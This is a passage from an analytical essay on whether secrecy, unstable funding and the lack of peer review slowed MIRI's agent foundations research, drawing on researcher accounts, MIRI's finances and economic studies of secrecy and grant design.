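Engineers could test some of these ideas by running them, and the programme had a more practical goal than agent foundations. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about agent foundations research done in secret.

Agent foundations was not fully open either. MIRI said that most of the research it ran alongside the 2017 programme was also nondisclosed-by-default, and that its public work was not representative of the whole. Outsiders don't know how much of the undisclosed work was agent foundations, but they know of at least one result. While describing in the 2018 update how different strands of research had helped each other, Soares mentioned that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem,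 which is on the 2014 agenda. The problem is how an agent can trust a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does. By Löb's theorem, the result behind the banknote puzzle, a consistent system can't prove in general that everything provable by a system of its own strength is true. An agent that insists on such a proof can therefore approve only successors weaker than itself.

Soares promised a paper on his solution "soon. Or, at least, eventually", and explained that he wasn't putting much time into writing papers. Anyone outside MIRI who was working on that problem in 2019 had reason to think a solution existed but could not use, check or improve on it. This is a small but definite drawback of the policy, and also of not writing up results, which happens in open research too.

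MIRI did publish other agent foundations work. It named two frameworks as its most interesting public research of 2020, and both bear directly on embedded agency.

Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames drop the usual assumption that an agent and its environment exchange inputs and outputs through a fixed channel. A Cartesian frame starts with a set W of possible worlds. It adds a set A of things the agent might do, a set E of things the environment might do, and a function

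A × E → W

that gives the world resulting from each pair of choices. The same worlds can have many different frames, so the boundary between agent and environment becomes a matter of how one divides up the situation. Garrabrant used this to define what it means for one agent to be part of another.

Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is for a reasoner whose hypotheses may not include the truth, as is normal for an agent smaller than its world. An infra-Bayesian reasoner has, roughly, a set of probability distributions over what might happen, where an ordinary Bayesian has only one, and it judges each action by its worst expected outcome across the set. It can then use a partial regularity, such as "every second digit will be zero", without having to guess the other digits.

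The policy allowed agent foundations researchers to publish substantial work and get comments on it. The dates also make it hard to blame secrecy for most of the slow progress. MIRI worked largely in the open from 2014 until about 2017 and produced logical induction in that time, but most of the agenda's fourteen problems remained unsolved. Altair, who works outside MIRI, had no theory ready to test after three years. Secrecy can't explain slow progress before it began or where it didn't apply, so at most it made an already slow field slower for a few years.

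### Secrecy between colleagues

Soares's case depended on researchers talking freely to one another behind closed doors. But Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and helped develop logical induction, wrote in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021) that MIRI became very secretive as its leaders came to expect powerful AI sooner. She said many researchers had secret projects, about which she learned almost nothing. She and others were told not even to ask colleagues what they were working on, because a colleague with a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. Instead, they were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects.

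This looks like a poor arrangement for a small group trying to find new concepts. Ten researchers form 45 possible pairs, and the executive would have to notice every pair worth introducing. An executive could probably spot two people working on the same problem, but would find it much harder to notice that one person's programming trick might solve another's logic problem. Soares was pleased about connections of this second kind in 2018, when he wrote of links between strands of research that had first looked unrelated. His own solution to the tiling problem came while he was concentrating on something else.

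The secrecy also extended beyond technical results. Taylor wanted to write a blog post estimating when AI would be developed, but people discouraged her, arguing that serious discussion of the subject would make AI arrive sooner. She later published similar forecasting work and invited readers to judge how dangerous it was.

Taylor's account is limited evidence. She left before MIRI announced its policy, and the rule about not asking may have been relaxed by then. She wrote four years later, in an essay that was highly critical of MIRI in other ways, and she didn't name a project that suffered because two people failed to talk. Her account has some second-hand support. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), an online dialogue with some pseudonymous participants, both Bird Concept and Kwa said they had heard former employees complain about having to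 work on part of a project without seeing the whole.

### A closed project in 2022 and 2023

Kwa described his own, different experience in more detail. From September 2022 he worked with a few other junior researchers at MIRI, with Soares as a part-time adviser. They began with the sharp left turn, in which an AI's abilities outgrow its good behaviour, and moved on to idealised models of how a system pursues goals. A year later Kwa was "pretty underwhelmed" by what they had produced.

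Soares kept most of his detailed ideas from the team because he thought they were close to ideas that could make AI more capable. According to Kwa, Soares saw some benefit in sharing them, but thought that a team good at research could manage without them and that this team's chance of success was too low to justify the risk. Kwa thought full access would have improved the project's odds, but he wasn't sure it would have made the project succeed.

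The other restriction limited what the team could tell everyone else. As Kwa understood it, ideas that came from Soares needed his approval before they were shared further, while team members could share their own ideas at their discretion. In practice the two were hard to tell apart, because the project's purpose was to absorb Soares's way of thinking and most of the team's ideas owed something to him. Before sharing anything, they would have needed a long conversation about which insights came from which, and Kwa said this strongly discouraged them from sharing at all.

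The clearest harm from secrecy emerged near the end, when the team talked to Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher who had once worked at MIRI. He pointed out so many problems with the research, and with the reasons for thinking it would help, that Kwa would have left the project sooner if he had heard them sooner. The most important was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for many easy discoveries to remain. As the institutional explanation predicts, the mistake survived in a closed project until an outsider saw it.

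Kwa said that the criticism would have led him to leave, and didn't say that the team would then have solved its problem. Early criticism can keep a researcher from spending a year on an unpromising project, which is valuable in a field with so few people, but it would not have made the team's question any easier.

Secrecy was only one of Kwa's many complaints. When he first explained the disappointing results, he blamed the team's inexperience, the difficulty of communicating with Soares, and Soares's unusual methods. He found the subject "super unforgiving" because the team needed approaches that were both tractable and relevant, and it repeatedly had to abandon ones that weren't.

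Kwa's teammates were more positive. Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, thought the secrecy rules "basically reasonable" and had learned more in a few months than at any other time, although the project had failed to solve any part of alignment. He estimated that communication problems with Soares had slowed the team by about a factor of two. Peter Barnett thought the team had often lost months on work that Soares considered unpromising, and would have chosen better projects if Soares had told them from the start that he wanted them to study cognition. Barnett didn't attribute this to secrecy. He thought Soares might have been testing their judgement, or might have believed that telling people what to do goes badly. Vivek Hebbar, whose work had attracted Kwa to the project, was still excited about a direction he credited to Soares's help.

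The dialogue also contains some evidence on repeated work. Kwa had hoped that Soares understood dangers that everyone else was neglecting, but the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, was already thinking about them. That counts against the idea that closed research was producing concepts nobody else had. Gillen's example is more ambiguous. The team tried to design a simple agent that could improve its beliefs without changing what its goal meant. Barnett noticed that the agent couldn't plan to gather evidence. Fixing this required the agent to model its own future planning, and the team ran into the problems that had motivated earlier MIRI work on self-trust and logical induction. All of that work was public, so researchers can repeat what others have done even without secrecy. Gillen felt that repeating the work had taught the team to respect it.

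At the end of the dialogue, Soares replied that he had never set out to mentor anyone. As he remembered it, he had been happy to provide money but reluctant to give much personal attention, Hebbar had asked whether they could settle for occasional attention, and they had given it a "sad/grudging shot". He thought someone who didn't know this would mistake the arrangement's flaws for avoidable errors. He also denied withholding more concrete problems. If he had seen a way to solve alignment through small experiments on a language model, he said, he would have been running them.

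In the discussion that followed, Soares also wrote that under the agreement he had made, the team's confidentiality obligations were to Hebbar and Hebbar's judgement, not to him. He said he had tried to tell everyone this but perhaps hadn't succeeded. Kwa then corrected his own account, saying that Soares had demanded secrecy only in a couple of cases and that the team had usually preferred to ask him. So the team seems to have kept quieter than its agreement required. A vague rule about dangerous ideas can easily have that effect, since a careful person who isn't sure whether the rule covers something will say nothing.

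### How dangerous were the ideas?

The team was cautious because Soares and Yudkowsky might have a way of thinking that was useful both for alignment and for building more capable AI. The team feared that if members talked about their work, other alignment researchers might pick up this way of thinking, and it might then reach OpenAI and speed up progress there. By 2023, Kwa thought they had never had enough evidence for this fear and should have shared more.

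A reader asked what evidence they had gone on, and Kwa answered with some very rough numbers. He put the chance that the way of thinking was useful for building AI at 15%. If it was useful, he guessed a 15% chance that it would spread even if the team was careful, and a 50% chance if the team talked to many people without publishing. Multiplying these gives

0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 and 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.075,

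or a total risk of about 2% to 8%. Earlier in the project he would have said that the chance of usefulness was 45%, which makes every figure three times as large.

| Chance the ideas are useful | Risk if careful | Risk if the team talks widely | Risk added by talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (Kwa in 2023) | 2.25% | 7.5% | 5.25 points |
| 45% (Kwa earlier) | 6.75% | 22.5% | 15.75 points |

The last column matters for the policy because the team ran some risk even when it was careful. By Kwa's later numbers, talking widely added about five percentage points to that risk.

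Whether the team was too secretive depends on how much talking would have helped. Kwa had worried that a project with a small chance of a big success, and a fixed chance of helping the wrong people, could do more harm than good. If a success would do as much good as a leak would do harm, the team should talk widely only if doing so raised its chance of success by more than 5.25 percentage points, which would be hard for inexperienced researchers working on a very hard problem. But the good and the harm are probably not equal. If a success meant a large step towards solving alignment, and a leak meant that some laboratory made slightly faster progress, the good might be a hundred times the harm. Talking would then be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by about a twentieth of a percentage point, and one conversation with a good critic might do that. Kwa gave no figure for this ratio,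 and his other numbers aren't enough to answer the question without it.

Kwa's estimate of usefulness fell by two thirds during the project. The team was therefore most cautious early on, when it had the least evidence about whether its ideas were any good. Kwa suggested that a group should instead work in public until it starts to get impressive results, and then go private. He thought a breakthrough was unlikely to arrive all at once, so there would be some warning. He granted that somebody could in theory work out the rest from what was already public, but doubted that machine-learning researchers would bother before seeing an impressive result. He was less confident about habits of thought, which are harder to contain.

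Soares defended a weaker claim than the one Kwa had attributed to him. He thought he might have ideas that could speed up AI if he put his mind to it. He wrote that this was very different from being confident that any of them would work, since most ideas don't.

Even a correct estimate of the risk would not show whether secrecy slowed the work. Secrecy can slow research and still be the right choice, just as safety rules slow down a chemistry laboratory. MIRI feared that its theories would help people build AI, but the powerful systems of the following years came out of deep learning, apparently without their help.

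### Secrecy in wartime science

Economists have better evidence on how secrecy affects research, because governments have sometimes imposed it suddenly and on a large scale. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies the American patent system during the Second World War. From 1940 the Patent Office could order an inventor to keep an invention secret and could refuse a patent for as long as the order lasted. Anyone who broke an order risked two years in prison. The office issued about 11,200 orders, covering roughly one in 25 applications, for inventions including radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. On 30 November 1945 it cancelled nearly all the orders still in force. By the end of the year fewer than 800 remained, most of them related to nuclear energy.

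Most secrecy orders stayed in force until the closing months of the war and then ended suddenly, so the time an invention spent in secret depended largely on when someone had applied for the patent. This let Gross compare inventions that had been secret for a long time with others. He could also compare firms that had received many orders with firms that had received few. His records cover at least three quarters of the applications that the patent office made secret. He left out the Manhattan Project, whose patents were exempt from the general release.

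Later patents were less likely to cite inventions that had been secret for a long time. After a closer look, Gross concluded that a generation of follow-on inventions was missing. Firms that had received many secrecy orders moved their patenting into other areas of technology, a shift that lasted until at least 1960, and some stopped patenting for a while. In an earlier version of the study, *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (Gross, 2019), he also found that secrecy reduced the number of newcomers to patenting. The orders did achieve their purpose, as new technical terms from the titles of secret patents hardly appeared elsewhere until the war was over.

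A firm under a secrecy order also lost its patent rights, and often the chance to sell its product, so it had a commercial reason to change fields that a researcher at a nonprofit doesn't have. The missing follow-on work is a closer parallel to MIRI, because it concerns what other people do when they can't build on a result. If MIRI's policy worked in the same way, it mostly harmed outside researchers, a harm that Soares wasn't very worried about. Even this parallel is loose, because thousands of firms might have followed up a radar patent, while only a few people outside MIRI might have followed up a result about tiling agents.

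The wartime procedure also shows how secrecy can last longer than anyone intends. Four government agencies reviewed each application, and a recommendation from any one of them was enough for a secrecy order, but all four had to agree to lift an order early, which took two to six months. Gross quotes an official of the time on the "natural tendency" to play safe and leave the order in place. One agency's records mark only 311 of 4,837 orders, or about 6%, as lifted. MIRI's default also favored secrecy, since releasing a result required an explicit decision and keeping it private did not. For its closed retreats, Soares described a "lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process" that needed everyone's active support before an idea could be shared outside. Under rules like these, many harmless results will stay private because nobody gets around to releasing them.

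The First World War offers a test of how scientists fare when they lose access to other people's work. It split the scientific world into an Allied camp, with Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp led by Germany and Austria-Hungary. Allied scientists boycotted their Central colleagues for years after the war. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) used this break to measure how much researchers depend on the best recent work. Highly productive scientists often form networks and mostly cite each other, as the three noted in a summary for VoxEU, so citations alone are not enough to measure that dependence. They therefore compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from home, before and after 1914.

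Citations of recent foreign work fell, and the titles of papers from the two camps became less alike. Scientists who had relied on foreign research then lost more productivity than the others. They produced less work that Iaria and colleagues call worthy of a Nobel nomination, and they introduced fewer new scientific terms, including terms that later appeared in patents. Iaria and colleagues also found that the loss was twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%. The most prolific scientists had the largest absolute declines.

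MIRI's researchers could still read whatever the rest of the world published. Outsiders who wanted to build on MIRI's work lost access, as did Kwa's team on a much smaller scale, since it depended on one person's ideas and could see only some of them. The study suggests that most of the harm comes from losing a few of the best sources. In agent foundations the best source was usually MIRI, so even partial secrecy could have done everybody else a lot of harm. That assumes the hidden work was good, which nobody outside can confirm. If it was mostly confused, as Soares thought early work tends to be, outsiders didn't lose much.

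Both studies are about practical invention and established sciences during world wars. Cryptography offers a closer case, involving a small secret group and a new mathematical concept. In 1970 James Ellis, of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that two people could in principle exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. For about three years, neither he nor his colleagues could find a mathematical function that would make this practical. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a new recruit who had studied number theory, heard about the problem and solved it within a day. In open research, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same general idea in 1976, and three researchers at MIT found essentially Cocks's solution the following year.

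GCHQ had the idea of public-key cryptography first, and Clifford Cocks found a working method there about four years before anyone outside did, so secrecy doesn't prevent deep conceptual work. But it took three years for somebody with the right background to hear of the problem inside GCHQ, and about one year outside. One case can't establish a rule, and Cocks might have been lucky. GCHQ acknowledged the discovery only in 1997, when the public version was already protecting purchases on the internet.

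## Did unstable funding slow the work?

Secrecy probably cost MIRI some donations, as Soares had expected. A year after he announced the policy, the winter fundraiser brought in $601,120 against a goal of $1 million. According to MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review*, several donors had said they disagreed with the policy or couldn't evaluate MIRI without more published research. Other possible reasons for the shortfall were outside MIRI's control. Ether, a cryptocurrency that some donors held, was worth much less than during the 2017 fundraiser, and some of them were waiting for the price to recover. A fundraiser's success also usually depended on one to four large donors, and many large donors gave only once or irregularly. In 2019 nobody gave more than $100,000.

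Income like this is unstable, but it slows research only if researchers leave, spend research time raising money, or never get hired. An organisation that saves in good years can avoid most of that, and MIRI did save.

### MIRI's income, spending and reserves

The figures below are in millions of dollars. Those up to 2024 come from the tax filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. Those for 2025 come from MIRI's *Independent Auditors’ Report for 2025*, which, unlike the filings, counts unrealised investment gains as income. Reserves are net assets. Runway is how long an organisation can continue on its reserves, calculated here as year-end reserves divided by the next year's spending. The 2025 runway uses the $8 million that MIRI (2025) expected to spend in 2026.

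| Year | Income | Spending | Reserves at year's end | Runway (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 2014 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 2015 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 2016 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 2017 | 5.9 | 2.1 | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| 2018 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 8.9 | 1.5 |
| 2019 | 4.8 | 6.1 | 8.6 | 1.1 |
| 2020 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 9.6 | 1.4 |
| 2021 | 25.6 | 6.8 | 29.6 | 5.6 |
| 2022 | 1.9 | 5.3 | 23.8 | 3.5 |
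| 2023 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 19.7 | 3.0 |
| 2024 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 15.2 | 2.0 |
| 2025 | 4.6 | 7.7 | 12.4 | 1.5 |

MIRI's income in 2021 was more than sixteen times its income in 2024, but its annual spending over those four years stayed between $5.3 million and $6.9 million. At the end of each year in the table, it had enough money to cover at least the next full year, a reserve few independent researchers have ever had.

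### The years when money was the limit

A shortage of money held MIRI back in 2016. That autumn's fundraiser ended about $160,000 short of its $750,000 target. In MIRI's *Post-fundraiser update* (2016), Soares explained that the institute wanted to give several potential researchers three-month trials but couldn't afford to try them all. Another $75,000 a year would probably have paid for one more trial over the next eighteen months. Donors closed the gap by late December, but money still limited the number of trials. The field's main institute had about four visible researchers, so one good recruit could have made a real difference.

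Logical induction came out the same year. MIRI had doubled its research team in 2015, then slowed hiring so that the newcomers could settle in. MIRI (2017) reported that these newcomers made some of the most notable contributions of 2016. So the field's best-known result came in one of MIRI's leaner years, from people hired before the shortfall. A lack of money didn't prevent it, although nobody can know what the people who missed out on a trial would have done.

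A year later, MIRI had plenty of money. Its next fundraiser passed the third and final target and raised $2.5 million in all (*MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update*, 2017). The institute planned to hire ten research staff in two years. MIRI (2018) reported that it had hired only two after the first year, despite having significantly more money than expected. It spent some of the surplus on recruitment workshops and a bigger summer internship programme. It also raised the pay of some staff, including people who had once asked for low salaries to keep costs down. Researchers had evidently been covering part of the earlier shortage by accepting lower pay.

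By the end of 2019, MIRI had added eight research staff, and a ninth was about to bring the team to 20 (MIRI 2019). Probably few of them joined to work on agent foundations. MIRI was looking for engineers for the programme it had started in 2017. It was hiring much more slowly for agent foundations, mostly from people it already knew through online forums, visits and events.

MIRI's well-funded years are hard to interpret. Its spending more than quadrupled between 2016 and 2020 and its largest project failed, as we would expect if the problems were intrinsically hard, but most of the extra money seems to have gone to a different kind of research. Nobody ran the more useful experiment of quadrupling the agent foundations team to see whether it solved more of the 2014 problems.

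In 2020 MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million, partly because it had relocated staff in response to the pandemic. It had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others, had given $903,000, and other contributors about $1.1 million. More than two thirds of this support came from Open Philanthropy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund then awarded another $563,000. MIRI decided not to hold a fundraiser that winter because it already had strong support and its leaders, who had just given up on their main project, wanted firmer plans before asking for more.

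MIRI then received two gifts of cryptocurrency, described in its *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). An anonymous investor gave tokens that MIRI sold for about $15.6 million, and Buterin, who invented the Ethereum network, gave ether worth about $4.4 million. The anonymous donor let MIRI spend at most $2.5 million of the larger gift each year from 2021 to 2024, with the remaining $5.6 million available in 2025. MIRI compared this to a multi-year grant in its *May 2021 Newsletter* (2021). It was about as secure as private funding gets, since the donor had handed over all the money at the start and could not take it back.

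The newsletter also announced finite factored sets, a major result in agent foundations that Garrabrant developed before the new money could have had any effect. His framework describes a set of possible worlds by independent factors, much as two coordinates describe a point on a map. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value, and one variable comes before another if its history is contained in the other's. This defines time without assuming a clock or a list of what causes what.

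MIRI's spending dropped in 2022 because it had scaled back its alignment research while it reconsidered its strategy, not because it was running out of money. On this evidence, a shortage of money limited MIRI's hiring in 2016 and probably before then, and may have slowed it a little in 2020, when reserves were lower than planned. A shortage of money can't easily explain anything that happened at MIRI between 2021 and 2024.

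### Why the agent foundations team lost its home

MIRI said it parted with its agent foundations team in June 2024 because Soares and Yudkowsky, the team's sponsors within the institute, no longer expected significant results in time.

MIRI had considered two alternatives, giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group with MIRI as its fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives donations for a project and handles its payroll and accounts. Under this arrangement, donors would have given money that only the team could use, as they already did for AI Impacts, another research group that MIRI housed. The announcement said only that parting ways "made the most sense", without explaining what was wrong with either option. It didn't mention a shortage of money.

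MIRI had no funding shortage in 2024. It expected to end the year with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years and more than it had usually had when it asked donors for help (MIRI, 2024). It cancelled a planned fundraiser. MIRI's *Independent Auditors' Report for 2024* (2025) lists about $6.1 million of its assets as restricted until a later date, but under the terms of a 2021 gift, this money became available in 2025.

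The team would not have been expensive to keep. Garrabrant received about $207,000 in pay and benefits in 2023, according to the tax filing. Four researchers at that rate would cost about $830,000 a year, or 13% of what MIRI spent in 2024. That excludes office space and support staff, but MIRI could have afforded twice as much.

MIRI shifted its spending from research to outreach. Research spending fell from $5.1 million in 2023 to $3.2 million in 2024 and $1.8 million in 2025, while outreach spending rose from $0.9 million to $3.8 million. Spending on technical research probably fell more steeply than the research total, because MIRI counts most of its policy work as research.

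A sponsor's choices after it gets more money can help show whether it lacked funds or lost belief in the work. MIRI's first fundraiser in six years, held in late 2025, was for communications and governance and raised $3.4 million, including matching funds. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Moskovitz gave $10 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). These donations roughly tripled its reserves. MIRI planned to use its stronger finances for new hires and ambitious projects, and announced no plan to bring the team back.

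In 2024, slow progress was mainly a cause of lost funding rather than a result of it. MIRI's leaders stopped paying for the work because they thought it was going too slowly for the time available, and the loss of funding then delayed it further. Their reason for stopping supports the intrinsic explanation, or at least doesn't conflict with it.

The agent foundations team had an institutional weakness, because it depended on the judgement of two people, Soares and Yudkowsky, and had to leave when they changed their minds. A head of department who loses faith in a tenured colleague's research usually can't end that person's job. For about ten years the team had benefited from this arrangement, since Soares and Yudkowsky believed in a subject that most university departments would not have supported. Dependence on them can explain work lost since early 2024, but not the slow progress of the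 previous decade.

### What happened to the researchers

Demski had been out of a job for a little over a month when he wrote about leaving MIRI in August 2024, and he hadn't secured any funding. For the sake of his sanity, he had mostly stopped worrying about money and gone back to research. He had also opened an account on Patreon, where supporters pay monthly. He preferred the idea of small payments from people who valued his work to regularly justifying it in grant applications.

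The highest tier on Demski's Patreon was at first $50 a month. His base pay at MIRI in 2024 was about $170,000, so he would have needed more than 280 supporters at that level to match it. Readers urged him to add higher tiers, and one person soon signed up for $500 a month. He still didn't expect Patreon to become his main income.

Losing the job didn't change his research questions. People inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue roughly as before, and he planned to keep working on the tiling problem of how an agent can trust its successors. He expected his conditions to improve in one respect, because he felt burned out by secret work and thought its lack of feedback slowed research significantly. He had started opening some of his research calls to the public. He lost months to the move, but it may also have given him more people to critique his work.

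Much of the known funding for his former colleagues now comes from Tallinn. The grants appear in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, together with grants to other people who work on the theory of agency:

| Recipient | Recommended in 2025 | Connection to the field |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 | Led by Sam Eisenstat, formerly of MIRI's team |
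| John Wentworth | $258,000 | Independent researcher |
| AFFINE | $244,000 | A network set up to support agent foundations researchers, including some who had left MIRI |
| David Lorell | $230,000 | Works with Wentworth |
| James Payor | $202,000 | Formerly at MIRI |
| CORAL | $140,000 | Vanessa Kosoy's research group |

These add up to about $1.7 million, or 5% of the $34.3 million the fund recommended in that round. The fund recommended $1.6 million for MIRI itself, most of it conditional on matching donations. The list has no entry for Garrabrant or Demski, though a network such as AFFINE can pass money on to individuals.

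Soares and Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, were two of the six people who evaluated applications in the fund's main track. The fund didn't publish how each of them voted, but their track recommended $251,000 for Eisenstat's programme. MIRI also agreed to receive half of the programme's total grant on its behalf, and at the end of 2025 it was holding $192,911 that only the programme could use. It had rejected much the same arrangement for the whole team a year earlier. A sponsor that no longer believes in a programme can evidently still give it some help, though a programme like Eisenstat's has to persuade somebody to renew its grant.

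### Independent researchers after FTX

MIRI sold its largest cryptocurrency gift soon after receiving it, which protected it when prices collapsed. Many independent researchers had no such protection. In February 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched the Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million that year, much of it for reducing the risks of AI. The fund also gave more than a hundred people budgets to make their own grants, which suited people with unusual projects and no employer. On 10 November its staff resigned, warning that the fund probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

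Even people who had already received money had to worry that the bankruptcy estate would demand it back, and it later sought nearly $5 million from Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the Alignment Forum. Applicants also turned to the remaining funders, which had to spread their money more thinly. In 2023 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, which had supported many independent alignment researchers, said it was unusually short of money. Its grants to individuals often lasted a year or less, so successful applicants soon had to apply again.

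Short grants can take a lot of time away from research. Suppose a researcher spends the last three months of every grant looking for the next one. Over three years, one-year grants would leave 27 months for research, and a single three-year grant would leave 33, or 22% more. If the researcher also needed a month after each search to get back into a difficult problem, the totals would be 24 and 32 months, a difference of a third. The longest uninterrupted stretch of work would grow much more, from under a year to more than two and a half years.

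For a group of ten researchers, a gain of 22% is equivalent to hiring about two more people on one-year grants. That would help, but it wouldn't raise the field's output from one major solved problem a decade to five. Interruptions could do more harm if some problems need two years of continuous thought, because a person who stops every nine months might never solve them. Nobody knows how many of the field's problems require such long stretches of work.

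University researchers write grant applications too. Danielle Herbert, Adrian Barnett and colleagues (2013) surveyed scientists who had applied for Australian medical research grants and found that a new proposal took an average of 38 working days. About a fifth of the proposals succeeded. But a professor whose proposal fails still has a salary, while an independent researcher may have to find another job.

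The Survival and Flourishing Fund reduces this risk for some people because it can make a "speculation grant" before a round is finished. Payor received $210,000 this way, slightly more than his eventual recommendation, and Wentworth received $200,000 of his $258,000. Eisenstat's programme received only $20,000 of its $593,000 early and had to wait for the rest.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund estimated that it would distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026. Of this, $14 million to $28 million was for the main round, according to the *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, and the rest was for other causes, including animal welfare and climate change. That is a lot of money compared with what agent foundations research costs, but Tallinn was the funder, so researchers who rely on it still depend on one person's priorities.

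Governments have started to offer an alternative. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which aims to use mathematical models and proofs to guarantee what an AI system will do. An Israeli nonprofit that had supported work on infra-Bayesianism welcomed the programme in *ALTER Israel 2024 Mid-Year Update* (2024) as a source of money for mathematical AI safety. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute and its partners launched the Alignment Project with £15 million, offering grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Its research topics include learning theory, game theory and computational complexity. Some agent foundations research fits these programmes well. Finding the right definition of an agent might be harder to fund, because applicants have to say what they intend to do, and people looking for a definition often can't.

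### Do longer grants produce better research?

The best-known evidence comes from biology. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso studied scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity. The institute appoints scientists for five years at a time, lets them change direction, and tolerates early failure at the first review. The usual alternative, a grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), pays for a defined project over a shorter period and is harder to renew without results.

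Hughes investigators are exceptional scientists, so Azoulay and his co-authors compared 73 of them with similar scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes, and adjusted for differences in their earlier records. The Hughes investigators published 39% more papers than expected, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published more papers that were cited less than their least-cited earlier work. These results fit the idea that secure funding encourages scientists to take risks.

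This supports the prediction that money without milestones works best, although the Hughes appointments were also generous, and the study can't fully separate the effects of their length and size. The comparison counts against blaming MIRI's slow progress on its funding. Its staff had salaries, freedom to change direction and leaders who tolerated failure, which is much closer to a Hughes appointment than to an ordinary grant. But they lacked the outside review. Hughes investigators had to defend their work to a panel of leading scientists every few years and received detailed comments, while much of MIRI's research was never reviewed by outside experts.

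Longer grants may also do less than the Hughes study suggests. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), Kyle Myers and Wei Yang Tham asked American professors how they would use hypothetical grants of different sizes and lengths. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks only if they already had tenure, and the effects on research strategy were small. Most would give up very little money for extra time. These answers concern hypothetical grants and come from people with university jobs, but they suggest that a three-year grant won't make researchers take more risks if they expect to be unemployed when it ends.

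Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011) found an even weaker effect when they compared scientists who had narrowly won NIH grants with others who had narrowly missed them. A grant, worth $1.7 million on average, led to only about one extra publication over five years, an increase of 7%. One likely reason is that many of the unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere. An agent foundations researcher has far fewer alternative funders, so a rejection probably does more harm.

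Losing funding altogether is more serious. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024), Tham, Joseph Staudt and colleagues used American tax and university records to follow people whose laboratories had a single major NIH grant. When a grant lapsed for more than 30 days before renewal, the laboratory's staff were 3 percentage points (about 40%) more likely to have no job in the United States afterwards than staff whose funding continued. Roughly half of those without a US job seemed to have left the country for good, and they became far less likely to publish. Those who still worked in the United States earned about 20% less than their counterparts in laboratories with uninterrupted funding. Trainees and junior staff suffered most.

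Most of these laboratories eventually got their money, but some had already lost people because of the delay. In a field as small as agent foundations, losing people is a bigger danger than the months spent on applications. Demski and Eisenstat continued after MIRI's team closed, but a newcomer with a good offer from a technology company might not have waited.

By contrast, when the Howard Hughes Medical Institute decided not to renew an investigator, it kept providing some money for about two years so that the person could wind down the laboratory or find another funder. By the rough estimate above, two more years for four agent foundations researchers would have cost MIRI about $1.7 million, a tenth of its reserves at the end of 2024. MIRI may have provided part of this support. Its 2024 tax filing lists $222,834 of "other" compensation for Garrabrant and $132,111 for Demski. These amounts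 could be severance pay, though the filing doesn't include their purpose. Demski was nonetheless applying for grants and jobs before he left.

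## Did the lack of journals and peer review slow the work?

MIRI's researchers had much of the security of Howard Hughes Medical Institute investigators but little of the outside review that those investigators receive. Their field also had no journal of its own until 2026.

Referees look for errors in a paper and for earlier work that its authors overlooked. Publication in a peer-reviewed journal also gives people who can't follow the mathematics, such as donors and hiring committees, some reason to trust the paper. Agency researchers got some of these benefits from one another and from online readers. The lack of formal review slowed them only if the benefits they missed would have led to more or better results.

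### What forum comments can replace

Agency researchers post much of their work on the Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018 as a deliberate alternative to a journal. According to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *AI Alignment Forum*, its founders explained that they might have invested in a conference or a journal if they had been starting two decades earlier, but they expected an online forum to provide faster and more comprehensive review. Nearly three years after the forum opened, several hundred researchers had written about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, according to its *Welcome & FAQ!* That is an average of 4.5 comments per post, more than the two or three reports a journal usually collects on a paper.

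Online readers quickly catch some mistakes of history and memory, which a knowledgeable reader can settle in minutes. For example, they disputed Altair's account of why Turing studied computation, and Kwa corrected his account of MIRI's secrecy rules after Soares replied to it. But checking a long proof can take days, and a commenter gets little credit for it. The editors of the Alignment Journal describe feedback on forums as extremely uneven, with deep expert review often missing for all but the most popular work. Researchers also exchange careful comments in private documents, which improves the work but leaves later readers with no record of what anyone checked and doesn't help newcomers who have no one to ask.

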